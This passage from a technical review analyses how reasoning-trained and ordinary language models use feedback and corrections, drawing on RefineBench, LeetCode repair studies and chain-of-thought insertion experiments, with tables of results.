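Reasoning-trained models did slightly better at self-refinement than ordinary ones. Over the five turns, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, Thinking-2507, gained 1.4 points, while the ordinary version, Instruct-2507, lost 1.6. Among OpenAI's models, the reasoning model o1 lost 0.2 points and the ordinary model GPT-4o lost 1.4. GPT-5, also a reasoning model, gained 1.7, while GPT-4.1 lost 1.6. The gap within each pair amounts to between 12 and 33 problems out of 1,000.

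R1's nearly constant score hides a decline. The share of checklist items it met fell from 44.8% to 34.5%, with most of the damage between its second and third answers, when 19.1% of items went from met to missed and only 8.1% went the other way. (R1 also wrote far shorter chains of thought after its first turn.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher when it reasoned for longer, but it did not improve much more from turn to turn. The models generally made little progress across turns. The main exception was law, where Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

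Most solvers stopped revising after three or four turns, although even the best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ended with fewer than a third of its responses complete. If learning to recheck their steps helped reasoning models notice more of what their answers lacked, it raised their scores on these problems by a few points at most.

### Four pairs under guided refinement

The guided results allow a more direct comparison. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct-2507 rose from 20.9% to 89.5%, closing 87% of its gap to 100%, or (89.5 − 20.9) / (100 − 20.9). Thinking-2507 rose from 16.0% to 77.5%, closing 73% of its gap, or 61.5 / 84.0. The other figures below use the same calculation, with the reasoning-trained model second in each pair.

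| Solver | First answer | Second answer | Fifth answer | Gap closed after one revision | Gap closed after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct-2507 | 20.9% | 63.0% | 89.5% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking-2507 | 16.0% | 44.8% | 77.5% | 34% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% | 40% | 68% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 6.5% | 30.5% | 59.3% | 26% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 44.9% | 70.5% | 40% | 68% |
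| o1 | 18.5% | 68.9% | 90.9% | 62% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 76.9% | 95.5% | 70% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 79.0% | 51% | 71% |

With 1,000 problems, the standard error on each score is at most 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain the differences in the final scores. In every pair, the solver with the higher final score had also closed more of the gap after one revision.

Only the Qwen pair clearly shares a base model. Alibaba released both versions in July 2025, and they have the same size and architecture. Even these two differ in more than reasoning training, since each had its own later instruction training.

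The Llama pair is a looser match because DeepSeek made its distilled model from Llama 3.3 70B, a later release than the Llama 3.1 that Lee and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 could already hold a conversation, but DeepSeek then trained it to imitate R1 on examples that almost all consist of one prompt and one response. This may have weakened its ability to handle a second message. If so, the loss comes from the format of the examples and not from the long reasoning in them. R1 itself, which was trained with reinforcement learning, closed 91% of the gap. Its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, was not among the 34 models.

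Reasoning training seems to help in only one pair, GPT-4o and o1, and that improvement may reflect general progress at OpenAI. The company has not disclosed whether its models share a base, and GPT-4.1, an ordinary model released a few months after o1, closed more of the gap than o1 did.

There is also no sign that reasoning training prevents good use of a checklist. The six highest final scores belong to models that Lee and colleagues class as reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at 98.2% and o4-mini at 96.4%. GPT-4.1 comes seventh. GPT-5 and the Qwen thinking model did much worse than o3-mini and o4-mini, and this difference needs explaining.

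### Did the token limit cut answers short?

Lee and colleagues limited every response to 10,000 tokens. That is ample for an ordinary model but tight for a reasoning model, since R1's reasoning on competition problems averaged nearly that many. A solver that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns a partial answer or none.

The study does not report how many responses were cut off, but its scores give some indication. A finished response that fails usually still meets several checklist items, while a blank one meets none. At the fifth turn, 79.0% of GPT-5's responses met every item, and its responses met 81.1% of the items on average. Those 79.0% contribute 79.0 points to that average, and the other 21.0% add only 2.1 points, so the responses in that second group met about 10% of their items.

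| Solver | Complete responses | Average share of items met | Share met by failed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Instruct-2507 | 89.5% | 96.4% | 66% |
| Qwen3 Thinking-2507 | 77.5% | 82.2% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 85.2% | 51% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 59.3% | 76.8% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 88.0% | 59% |
| o1 | 90.9% | 94.6% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.5% | 97.8% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 81.1% | 10% |

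GPT-5 and the Qwen thinking model stand out because it is hard to see how a model could read a list of missing points, write a full revision and still miss nine items in ten. GPT-5's first answers show the same pattern. More of them were complete than GPT-4.1's (27.5% against 23.4%), but they met far fewer items on average (53.4% against 67.9%).

If we exclude the estimated share of blank responses, the ordinary models' lead disappears in both pairs. The estimate assumes that GPT-5's failed responses are either blank or ordinary failures, and that the ordinary failures meet 51% of their items, as GPT-4.1's do. About 17% of all GPT-5's responses would then be blank, and about 95% of the rest would be complete, the same as for GPT-4.1. For the Qwen thinking model, the same method gives about 15% blank and 92% of the rest complete, slightly above the Instruct version's 89.5%.

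The calculation is rough, and a refusal or a technical fault would look the same as a cut-off response. It raises the distilled Llama's score only from 59% to 63%, still below Llama 3.1's 70%.

Cut-off answers could also explain part of the reasoning models' small advantage in self-refinement. A model whose first answer was blank can improve its score by finishing on the second turn, without finding any mistake. GPT-5's average share of items met rose by 5.2 points over the five turns, while GPT-4.1's fell by 3.7.

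The RefineBench results are poor evidence that reasoning training makes a model ignore feedback. The results for the closest pair, Qwen's, are consistent with no difference. A rerun with a higher limit would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### What a checklist item gives away

Many solvers came close to a perfect score on RefineBench within five turns, but Jiang and colleagues' solvers were still well below a perfect score on their own tasks after ten rounds. The difference is largely due to what the feedback contains.

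One RefineBench problem is to pick the three correct combinations from a list of eight, each made up of a type of mimicry, two species and a trait. One item on its checklist is whether the response lists only the correct combinations, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8". A solver that misses this item receives the full answer as feedback. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a filter would have hidden the answer.

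Most items reveal less than that. Another problem asks for the probability that a marble jumping at random along a row of numbered bins escapes through a portal in bin 2025 before it lands on a torch in bin 2024 and melts. The key is that this probability is constant across all starting bins below 2024 and constant across all those above 2025. One checklist item points to this fact, and another is to set up and solve equations for the two regions. That leaves the solver with a pair of linear equations, which give the answer 3/10.

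A masked critique of a competition problem may point out an error and suggest a direction, but the solver usually has more left to derive. AIME scoring is also stricter, because the final number has to be right. GPT-4.1 marks RefineBench responses using the question and the checklist, without the reference answer, so in the marble problem it has to judge for itself whether the solver solved the equations correctly. It agreed with human experts 90% of the time. A near-perfect score therefore means that GPT-4.1 found every requirement met, though some answers could still be wrong.

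In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues gave two solvers the full checklist of what a good answer should contain, without telling them which items they had missed. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% in plain self-refinement and 69.7% with full guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% and 94.7%. Roughly two thirds of the benefit of guidance thus came from the checklist itself, and the rest from being told which items were missing.

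RefineBench therefore mostly measures whether a solver adds what it has been told to add, which strong reasoning and ordinary models both do. The same explanation fits the near-perfect scores that Yen and colleagues found on instruction-following tasks, where solvers saw a verdict on every requirement. Neither result shows how well a solver can work out a correction on its own.

### Failed tests on 32 hard programming problems

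A failed test leaves the solver more to work out, because it shows, for example, that the program gave 122 when the answer was 118, but not why. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave this kind of feedback to two pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are one of the best-matched pairs available, since they share a base model and have the same number of parameters. The other pair is GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, whose relationship OpenAI has not disclosed.

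All four models first attempted 450 problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, in both Python and Java. Zhang and Kothari then selected the 32 problems that the models had failed most often, 26 rated hard and 6 medium. Each model had up to ten attempts per problem. After a wrong answer, it received the test case, the expected output and its own output. After a crash, it received the error message. If the program was too slow or used too much memory, it received only an instruction to make the algorithm more efficient. Every prompt included all the earlier programs and feedback.

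R1 and o4-mini kept improving over the ten rounds, while V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often levelled off after one or two. In a calibration run using the main experiment's settings, R1 solved 22 of 32 problems (68.8%), with a median of four attempts.

In the main experiment, the number of failed programs sets a minimum for each solver's final success rate. R1 wrote 131 failed programs in Python. Each problem it never solved accounts for ten of them, so it left at most 13 problems unsolved and solved at least 19. Each cell below gives the Python figure first, then the Java figure.

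| Solver | Solved at first attempt in the earlier test | Failed programs over ten rounds | Minimum solved by the end | Share solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 / 4 | 257 / 274 | 7 / 5 | 22% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 131 / 146 | 19 / 18 | 59% / 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 / 3 | 248 / 263 | 8 / 6 | 25% / 19% |
| o4-mini | 10 / 9 | 91 / 79 | 23 / 25 | 72% / 78% |

V3 and GPT-4.1 mini made most of their progress early, so the problems they solved cannot have involved many failed attempts, and their true totals are probably close to these minimums. The reasoning-trained models apparently solved two to five times as many problems as their ordinary counterparts.

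The reasoning-trained models' advantage was much larger for wrong answers than for programs that were too slow. Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next program passes more tests, even if it still fails overall. For wrong answers, the feedback contained a concrete example to reason from. Across both languages, the reasoning-trained R1 and o4-mini fixed 163 of 292 such errors (56%), while V3 and GPT-4.1 mini fixed 244 of 892 (27%). For slow programs, the feedback only asked for a faster algorithm, and the figures were 25 of 111 (23%) and 21 of 119 (18%).

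On a problem about making all the numbers in a list equal at the lowest cost, o4-mini's first program checked too few possible target values and passed 98.3% of the tests. After seeing a failed test, o4-mini added more values and passed 99.1%. After a second failed test, it added still more, and its third program passed everything. On a problem about finding paths in a tree, all ten of R1's programs were too slow. R1 changed the way it stored and restored information about the path, but its sixth program, like its first, took time proportional to the square of the tree's size. Nine of the ten programs passed exactly 99.56% of the tests.

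### How much of the coding result is due to reasoning?

R1 and o4-mini are also better at programming than their counterparts. On the original 450 Python problems, R1 solved 84.0% at the first attempt and V3 72.4%, while o4-mini solved 89.1% and GPT-4.1 mini 76.2%. A model that is better at programming will repair more programs even if it makes no more use of the feedback. The experiment also had no baseline in which the solvers made ten attempts without feedback.

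The selection of problems affects these results, especially R1's. R1 had failed all 32 problems at its first attempt, in both languages, and some of those failures were probably bad luck that another try would have fixed. V3 and GPT-4.1 mini had nearly as few early successes and as many further attempts, so luck alone is unlikely to explain why R1 moved so far ahead of them. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026), which studied repeated code repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found that recovery from a failed program is "overwhelmingly a task-level property", meaning that it depends mainly on the problem. If so, a different set of 32 problems could produce quite different success rates.

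The opening prompt put the ordinary models at a disadvantage by asking for executable code only, without unnecessary explanations. A reasoning-trained model can still analyse the failed test in its chain of thought, but an ordinary model that follows the prompt has to start writing the new program at once. It might have done much better if the prompt had let it explain the error first. The experiment may therefore show only that thinking before a revision helps, rather than that reasoning training does.

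The other detail is a sampling setting called top-p. Zhang and Kothari set it to 0.3, which restricts each choice of token to the most likely ones that together make up 30% of the probability. Often that leaves a single token. They chose this value because R1 did well with it. They also used it for V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, but left o4-mini at its default settings. This restriction makes a model more likely to write nearly the same program again. It may matter less for R1, whose long chain of thought gives it more chances to arrive at a different program.

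This study's set-up favoured the reasoning-trained models, just as the token limit in RefineBench favoured the ordinary ones. Still, a two- to fivefold difference is large, and it is concentrated in wrong answers, as we would expect if reasoning helps a solver interpret evidence.

The two studies are also compatible if we distinguish uptake from repair. When feedback states what to add, strong models of both kinds add it, so reasoning makes little difference. A failed test shows only that something is wrong, so a model that can trace the failure to its cause will repair more programs. *FeedbackEval* (2025) suggests that explanations are somewhat more useful than test results to models in general. It tested five models on code repair, including GPT-4o and R1, and found success rates of 62.9% with comments from a model acting as an expert, 57.9% with test results, and 63.6% with mixed feedback.

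### One model with its reasoning switched on and off

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a different kind of comparison, because extended thinking is a mode of a single model. The two modes share a base model and all later training, so comparing them isolates the effect of writing a long chain of thought on a revision. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show the effect of reasoning training.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Claude with extended thinking had the highest first-attempt accuracy of the five solvers on AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and TriviaQA, but its accuracy levelled off below the target both with and without extended thinking.

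The failures that remained after ten rounds looked much the same in both modes. The table shows the share that o4-mini labelled as resistance in each mode.

| Task | Extended thinking off | Extended thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |

The share is never higher with extended thinking on, but the differences are tiny except on GPQA, where a single case may account for the whole difference. Each share is a percentage of the problems that mode failed to solve, so a mode that left half as many unsolved would show half as much resistance overall at the same percentage. The table therefore shows that extended thinking did not change the character of the remaining failures, but it does not show whether the number of failures changed.

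The two modes also ran at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0 with extended thinking off, so that Claude always picked the most likely token, and to 1 with thinking on, as Anthropic advises. With thinking on, Claude could therefore vary its answers more from round to round, which should have helped it find the right one. It still levelled off below the target, which suggests that neither a long chain of thought nor extra variety is enough to make a solver use all its feedback.

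Extended thinking does not appear to make Claude worse at following instructions. R&D World, a trade publication, reported that Claude 3.7 scored 93.2% with extended thinking and 90.8% without it on IFEval, a test of instruction following. However, the model receives those instructions before it answers, so the result may not apply to corrections, which require the model to give up an answer it has already reached.

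## What a correction does inside a chain of thought

Accuracy scores measure how often a model's second answer is right, but not how the correction affected the reasoning that led to it. To study this effect, several groups have stopped chains of thought partway, inserted a solution, an error or a new fact, and let the model continue.

### What the solver can see of its earlier reasoning

A reasoning model writes a new chain of thought after each comment, but it may no longer have the old one. According to DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model*, a guide to one of the company's earlier services, each new prompt contained the previous answers without the chains of thought behind them. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the same rule for the newer V4 models, unless the model has used a tool such as a search. Developers must then send the old chain back.

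Other companies have changed their defaults. OpenAI's models did not receive their earlier reasoning by default until GPT-5.6, which receives it if the developer's software passes on the earlier responses. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as the first models in their lines to keep earlier reasoning by default. Google's *Thought signatures* describes how Gemini's reasoning carries over in encrypted records that developers return with each request.

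Most solvers tested in 2025 were therefore probably given their earlier answers but not their earlier chains of thought. For example, Jiang and colleagues' prompt repeated only the answers and comments, so Claude 3.7 with extended thinking probably had no access to its earlier chains.

Removing the chain of thought from the prompt and keeping it both have drawbacks. Suppose a solver overlooks Alice in its chain of thought, answers "six" without explanation, and is then told that someone is missing from the count. If the chain is gone, the solver can't see its earlier count and has to work through the puzzle again. It may leave Alice out again, though at least it starts afresh. If the chain is still in the prompt, the solver can find the faulty line. But the prompt also contains perhaps thousands of tokens leading to six, and language models tend to continue a text in keeping with what came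 before.

The retry prompt in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) is designed to let the solver use its previous solution to a competition problem without being drawn into repeating it. The prompt includes that solution with its steps numbered and lists the steps that an automated review flagged. The solver must solve the problem from scratch, use the flags to decide what to distrust, and not assume that the other steps are correct. A second version of the prompt adds the reviewers' explanations, so comparing the two shows how much the location of an error helps without an explanation.

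### A correct solution in the middle of the reasoning

The most a correction can provide is a complete correct solution. In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted one directly into the chain of thought. They tested three models on the AIME 2024 problems: versions of Llama 70B and Qwen 7B distilled from R1, and DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning.

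Each model first solved the problems normally. The researchers cut its chain into "thoughts" wherever the words "Wait" or "Alternatively" appeared. They then kept the chain up to the first cut, added "Alternatively," and the full reference solution with its answer, and let the model continue. They repeated this at every later cut, and also inserted the solution at the beginning, after "Okay, so".

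All the models wrote more reasoning, often a great deal of it, and frequently doubted or dropped the solution, although a model that recognised it could have just given its answer. On one problem, none of them reached the correct answer, 315, with any confidence. In one chain, the model returned to 315 nearly 3,000 tokens later and wrote that, given the time available, "the initial calculation of 315 might be correct". The opposite pattern appeared only twice. In one case, DeepScaleR consistently accepted the solution once it came after the 17th thought.

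Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack robust ways to use outside corrections, but their evidence is narrower. They mostly report how many tokens the models wrote after the solution, and a model can check a solution at length without rejecting it. They give no overall rate of wrong final answers. The benchmark and two of the three models are also small.

A bigger problem is that the solution was presented as the model's own next idea, with nothing to indicate that it came from someone who knew the answer. It followed a word that introduces many ideas these models later abandon. A model that accepted every such idea would reason badly, and the experiment included no wrong solutions to test whether the models could distinguish them from correct ones.

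Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result from a similar test in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They took a model's own correct conclusions, removed the sentences stating the final answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively". The R1-distilled Qwen 7B, which Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues also used, ended with the right answer 94.8% of the time. Qwen3-8B did so only 71.4% of the time, after almost 8,000 more tokens. These solutions were in the model's own words, and it could sometimes solve the problems unaided. A reference solution to a problem beyond the model's ability is harder for it to check, so some of the doubt in the first experiment may reflect a lack of skill.

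### Interrupting with new information

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how models respond to updates labelled as coming from the user. They changed a detail in each problem, such as a number, and let the model start on the altered version. At a point between 10% and 90% of the way through its usual chain, they inserted an update that restored the original problem. They had warned the model in its instructions that such updates might come. Models that worked on the altered problems without the update scored close to zero, so ignoring it almost guaranteed a wrong answer.

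The main tests used three open models: Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral Small 1.2. Accuracy dropped by up to 60%, and late updates generally reduced it the most. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures. For updates at the 30% point, it attributed about 80% of the errors to what they call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is correct and continues with the original version. In one programming problem, the update changed the minimum score from 0 to 1. The model quoted the update, reread the original statement, noted the conflict and went back and forth between the two. GPT-OSS rarely did this.

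A short addition in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning, eliminated the loss on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. A paraphrase worked about as well. The models could evidently do the revised calculation on these problems but had not accepted the new information. On AIME and programming problems, the addition only reduced the loss, so the difficulty of those problems may also have contributed.

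When the models received an update partway through their reasoning, they usually wrote fewer tokens in total than a restart would have required. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its normal amount of reasoning.

Two further results are relevant to the experiment with inserted solutions. Wu and colleagues also sent the update as an ordinary user message, which worked better than inserting it into the chain without the addition, but slightly worse than inserting it with the addition. Text placed inside a chain may therefore have less effect than the same text in a conversation. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 also responded appropriately to updates, but the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which is about the size of DeepScaleR, did much worse even on easy problems.

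An update is also easier to accept than a correction in one respect, because it changes the question and the model can abandon its earlier work even if that work contained no mistake. The main tests covered only open models, because developers of closed models don't let outsiders edit a chain of thought while the model is writing it.

### Second thoughts and edited conclusions

How an inserted step is phrased also affects its influence. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading steps into chains of thought on multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU. Each step restated the options, either with the labels shifted by one letter or with an error in the option the chain had originally chosen. One version of the step read as ordinary forward reasoning, and the other as a second thought that went back to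 check the options.

The researchers counted a model as consistent if it openly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or if it followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. With shifted labels on GPQA, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B was consistent 40.4% of the time when the step read as forward reasoning and 68.8% when it read as a second thought. Across six models, two datasets and two kinds of error, second thoughts produced the higher rate in 21 of 24 comparisons. Xiong and colleagues suspect that models sometimes ignore a plain continuation and continue their earlier reasoning, while a phrase that signals rechecking prompts them to recheck.

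In a second experiment, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought to a different option and recorded whether the final answer agreed with the new conclusion. The experiment is a rare matched test of reinforcement learning because it compares the R1-distilled Qwen 32B with Skywork's OR1, which is the same model after further reinforcement learning.

| Model | Followed the edited conclusion, GPQA | Followed the edited conclusion, MMLU |
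|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| OR1 (same model, more reinforcement learning) | 29.9% | 49.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 13.4% |

Reinforcement learning made OR1 less likely to adopt a conclusion that someone else had put into its reasoning. This fits the expectation that such training makes a model more likely to keep its own answer. However, many of the edits must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and a good reasoner should ignore those, so the experiment does not distinguish stubbornness from good judgement.

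### Recovery from planted errors

Inserting errors instead of solutions shows how well a model can correct itself. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced a mistake, for instance by turning 1.5 into 15, multiplication into division, or "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". The first model continued from there as if it had written the mistake itself. In a variant, all seven models continued from the same openings, written by a different model.

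Each cell below gives accuracy without an error, then with an error in the model's own opening, then with an error in the shared opening. GSM-Symbolic consists of grade-school problems with the names and numbers changed.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 / 89.3 / 87.0 | 98.4 / 80.0 / 76.8 | 91.9 / 90.0 / 90.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 / 66.4 / 24.0 | 95.0 / 70.0 / 30.0 | 85.5 / 61.6 / 50.8 |
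| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 / 43.1 / 46.4 | 94.0 / 41.0 / 54.0 | 75.0 / 52.2 / 51.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 / 41.8 / 39.0 | 93.0 / 46.0 / 45.0 | 85.1 / 54.0 / 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 / 12.1 / 16.3 | 94.0 / 11.0 / 22.0 | 57.8 / 25.4 / 28.0 |

Silver and colleagues conclude that every model except R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. R1 was the most robust, losing only 2 points on MATH-500, but it lost 18 to 22 points on GSM-Symbolic, which is also meaningful.

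R1 and QwQ are the two reasoning-trained models in the test. With its own opening, QwQ recovered more often than the ordinary Llama and Qwen models. With the shared opening, it did much worse than both on the grade-school problems, because it often failed to start its usual self-checking after text in an unfamiliar style. Whether a model uses the self-checking it learned in training may therefore depend on the style of the preceding text. This matters for corrections because they are in someone else's words.

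The set-up for R1 is in some doubt because Silver and colleagues ran the models through outside services and could not guarantee that each one continued from the text supplied. A model that started over would appear to have recovered from the error. R1's losses on GSM-Symbolic suggest that it did receive the errors at least some of the time.

Models can recover from a mistake without correcting it in their chain of thought. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started models' chains with an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. On GSM8K, R1-distilled models with 8 to 32 billion parameters openly corrected the mistake in less than 6% of cases. In 55 to 78% of cases, the chain still contained the mistake and reached a wrong conclusion, but the model then gave the right final answer. In one example, the chain concluded $20 and the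 answer after it was $18. Hiding the question did not remove the effect, so the models were not just solving the problem again from the beginning. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake far more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

The models rarely recovered from their own errors in this way. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of at most 1.9%, but this is out of all problems, including the many that the model reasoned through correctly. Of the problems where the chain of thought ended wrong, the final answer was right in 0 to 11%, depending on the model and benchmark, which is still far below the rates for planted mistakes.

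The likely reason is that the model would not have made the planted mistake itself. It can compute 3 + 4 correctly, so it has what it needs to notice the slip. When it makes its own mistake, it has to find it with the same knowledge that produced it. Critics mostly comment on mistakes the solver made itself, so tests with planted errors probably overstate how well a solver can repair its own work.

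### Bound to the opening approach

Liao and colleagues studied how much a model's final answer depends on the beginning of its chain of thought. They had R1-distilled Qwen 7B and Qwen3-8B solve 60 AIME problems 64 times each, and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step. To judge that step, they ended the chain there and asked for an answer. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved. When the answer from the first step alone was wrong, the 7B model's final accuracy was on average 40% lower than when that answer was right. The difference was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest, and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

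This is a correlation, and it probably overstates the effect of the first step. A model tends to both start and end badly on problems that are difficult for it, and sorting the problems into three levels of difficulty only partly controls for this. A first step can also count as wrong merely because it is unfinished.

Changing the first step directly gives better evidence. In the test with the models' own conclusions, Liao and colleagues also changed the answer by 1 or 10 and left everything else the same. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. Both models usually failed to correct a wrong result at the end of otherwise sound reasoning. Qwen3-8B had also abandoned many correct results, so its rechecking did not separate correct results from wrong ones very well.

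For a tougher test, Liao and colleagues built LaBoR, a set of 53 competition problems, each paired with a wrong first step. They kept only first steps from which two R1-distilled models had failed to recover. Most of the eight models tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower with the wrong step than when starting from the question alone (roughly two to six problems). The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. These losses are much smaller than 40%, partly because scores were low to begin with, and even Qwen3-235B solved only 47.2% of the problems.

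OR1 lost 9.4 points on LaBoR, while the distilled model Skywork built it from lost 3.7. The difference is about three problems, so it is only weak evidence that further training makes a model more dependent on how its reasoning begins.

A model can recover from slips planted in its reasoning and still depend heavily on how that reasoning opens, because a slip and a bad opening call for different checks. A slip usually conflicts with something the model can look up or recompute. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the altered text gave an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, and Llama 3.3 detected the mismatch with the 1.2 given in the problem.

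An approach can be wrong without conflicting with any single line. If a solver begins the Alice puzzle by assuming that the brother's sisters are the six the question mentions, rereading the numbers won't reveal the error, because each check relies on the same assumption and so confirms the answer. The solver has to question the assumption and discard everything that follows from it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they tested were low-level and may have been easy to spot, and they propose testing mistakes that change the whole direction of a solution.

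Pointing out a wrong number may therefore not be enough. If the approach is wrong, a solver can fix the number and still arrive at the same kind of answer. A critic's comment such as "Alice is also her brother's sister" addresses the assumption directly.

### R1's reasoning on later turns

R1 rechecks its work while solving a problem, but this largely disappears when it reviews a finished answer. Lee and colleagues analysed its chains of thought during self-refinement on RefineBench and found that the number of reasoning tokens fell by 69.7% after the first turn. Phrases that signal checking or self-correction, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", also became much rarer, though some of that decline is due to the chains of thought being shorter.

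One problem is to find the average number of balls someone must throw at random into three boxes before no two boxes contain the same number. On the first turn, R1 tried one way of tracking the boxes, found a difficulty, and considered two other ways. By the third turn, it was checking whether the existing solution was consistent, and it concluded that the solution was complete and correct and needed no substantial changes.

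Between its first and second answers, R1 fixed fewer than 3 in 100 of the checklist items it had missed. Of all items, 53.3% stayed unmet and only 1.4% went from unmet to met. Between the second and third answers, R1 fixed about 14 in 100 of the unmet items, but more items went from met to unmet than from unmet to met.

The second-turn chains may be shorter partly because of what R1 could see of its earlier work. Under DeepSeek's rules, it would have seen its first answer but not the false starts and doubts in the reasoning behind it. A finished answer presents one line of argument and gives little sign of where the model was unsure. Checking that answer for consistency also takes less work than solving the problem, which could shorten the chains further.

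These measurements all come from turns without external feedback. They show that R1 does not resume its long search for errors when a prompt only asks for improvements. R1 does much better under guided refinement, which suggests that a specific comment can produce changes that a general request does not.

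## Why models repeat a wrong answer after being corrected

When a model fails to use a correction, it often repeats its old answer rather than giving a new wrong one. Researchers have looked for the cause in the model's training, its confidence, the question, and the earlier answers in the prompt. Most of their tests used small models or models without reasoning training, so the results may not apply to reasoning-trained models.

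### Training on single answers

Liu and colleagues blame single-turn reinforcement learning. They trained small models to solve mathematics problems in one attempt, then gave them five turns at each problem, with a request to try again after each failure. On problems that the trained model failed five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. (This was probably Qwen2.5 3B, the model in most of their experiments.)

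There is no matching figure for that model before training. However, Liu and colleagues also compared models that other groups had published with the versions those groups started from. They counted an answer as distinct if the model had not already given it on an earlier turn. The share of distinct answers fell in every pair for which they report results, including these four:

| Model | Training algorithm | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
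|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, compares each attempt with others at the same question. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of it. PPO is an older method that uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to do. The table isn't a ranking of the algorithms, because the models differ too.

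The 15.4% figure is puzzling because a model that gives the same answer five times still has one distinct answer in five, or 20%. Either these models had more than five turns or some of their replies contained no usable answer.

A bigger problem is that the "before" models in these four pairs are base models, which have only learned to continue text. Their answers may vary because the models are erratic, and a random guess counts as much as a considered revision under this measure. One printed example, a puzzle, shows the difference. Each letter has a value from −2 to 2, the values repeat every eight letters, and one of them, X, is unknown. The letters of "numeric" add up to −1, and the six letters with known values add up to −2, so X is 1.

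Before training, the model answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1, with hardly any calculation. Its fourth answer was right, but the grader marked it wrong, perhaps because the model had written "X = 1" instead of "1", and the model then changed its answer. After single-turn training, the model answered 2 all five times and repeated the same faulty derivation almost word for word. The untrained model seems to have been guessing among five numbers, although Liu and colleagues describe it as adaptive.

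Guessing a different option after a wrong answer can still improve a model's score on multiple-choice questions. Single-turn training on mathematics raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 7B solved within five attempts from 56.4% to 85.1%, but its score on GPQA, where each question has four options, fell from 62.5% to 50.8%. We would expect this drop if the trained model no longer tried different options. The drop isn't general, though, since Llama 3.2 3B gained almost 12 points on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU Pro after the same training.

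Single-turn training therefore seems to make repetition worse, but it can't be the only cause. The 1.5B model repeated itself most of the time even before this training, and on certain questions so did some of the ordinary Llama models in the friction study. The printed prompts limit each reply to 100 words, which leaves no room for a long chain of thought. These experiments therefore test the kind of reward that reasoning-trained models receive more than they test long reasoning.

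### The mathematics of repetition

Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If a model gives each possible answer y to a question with probability q(y), the chance that two independent samples give the same answer is Σ q(y)², called the collision probability.

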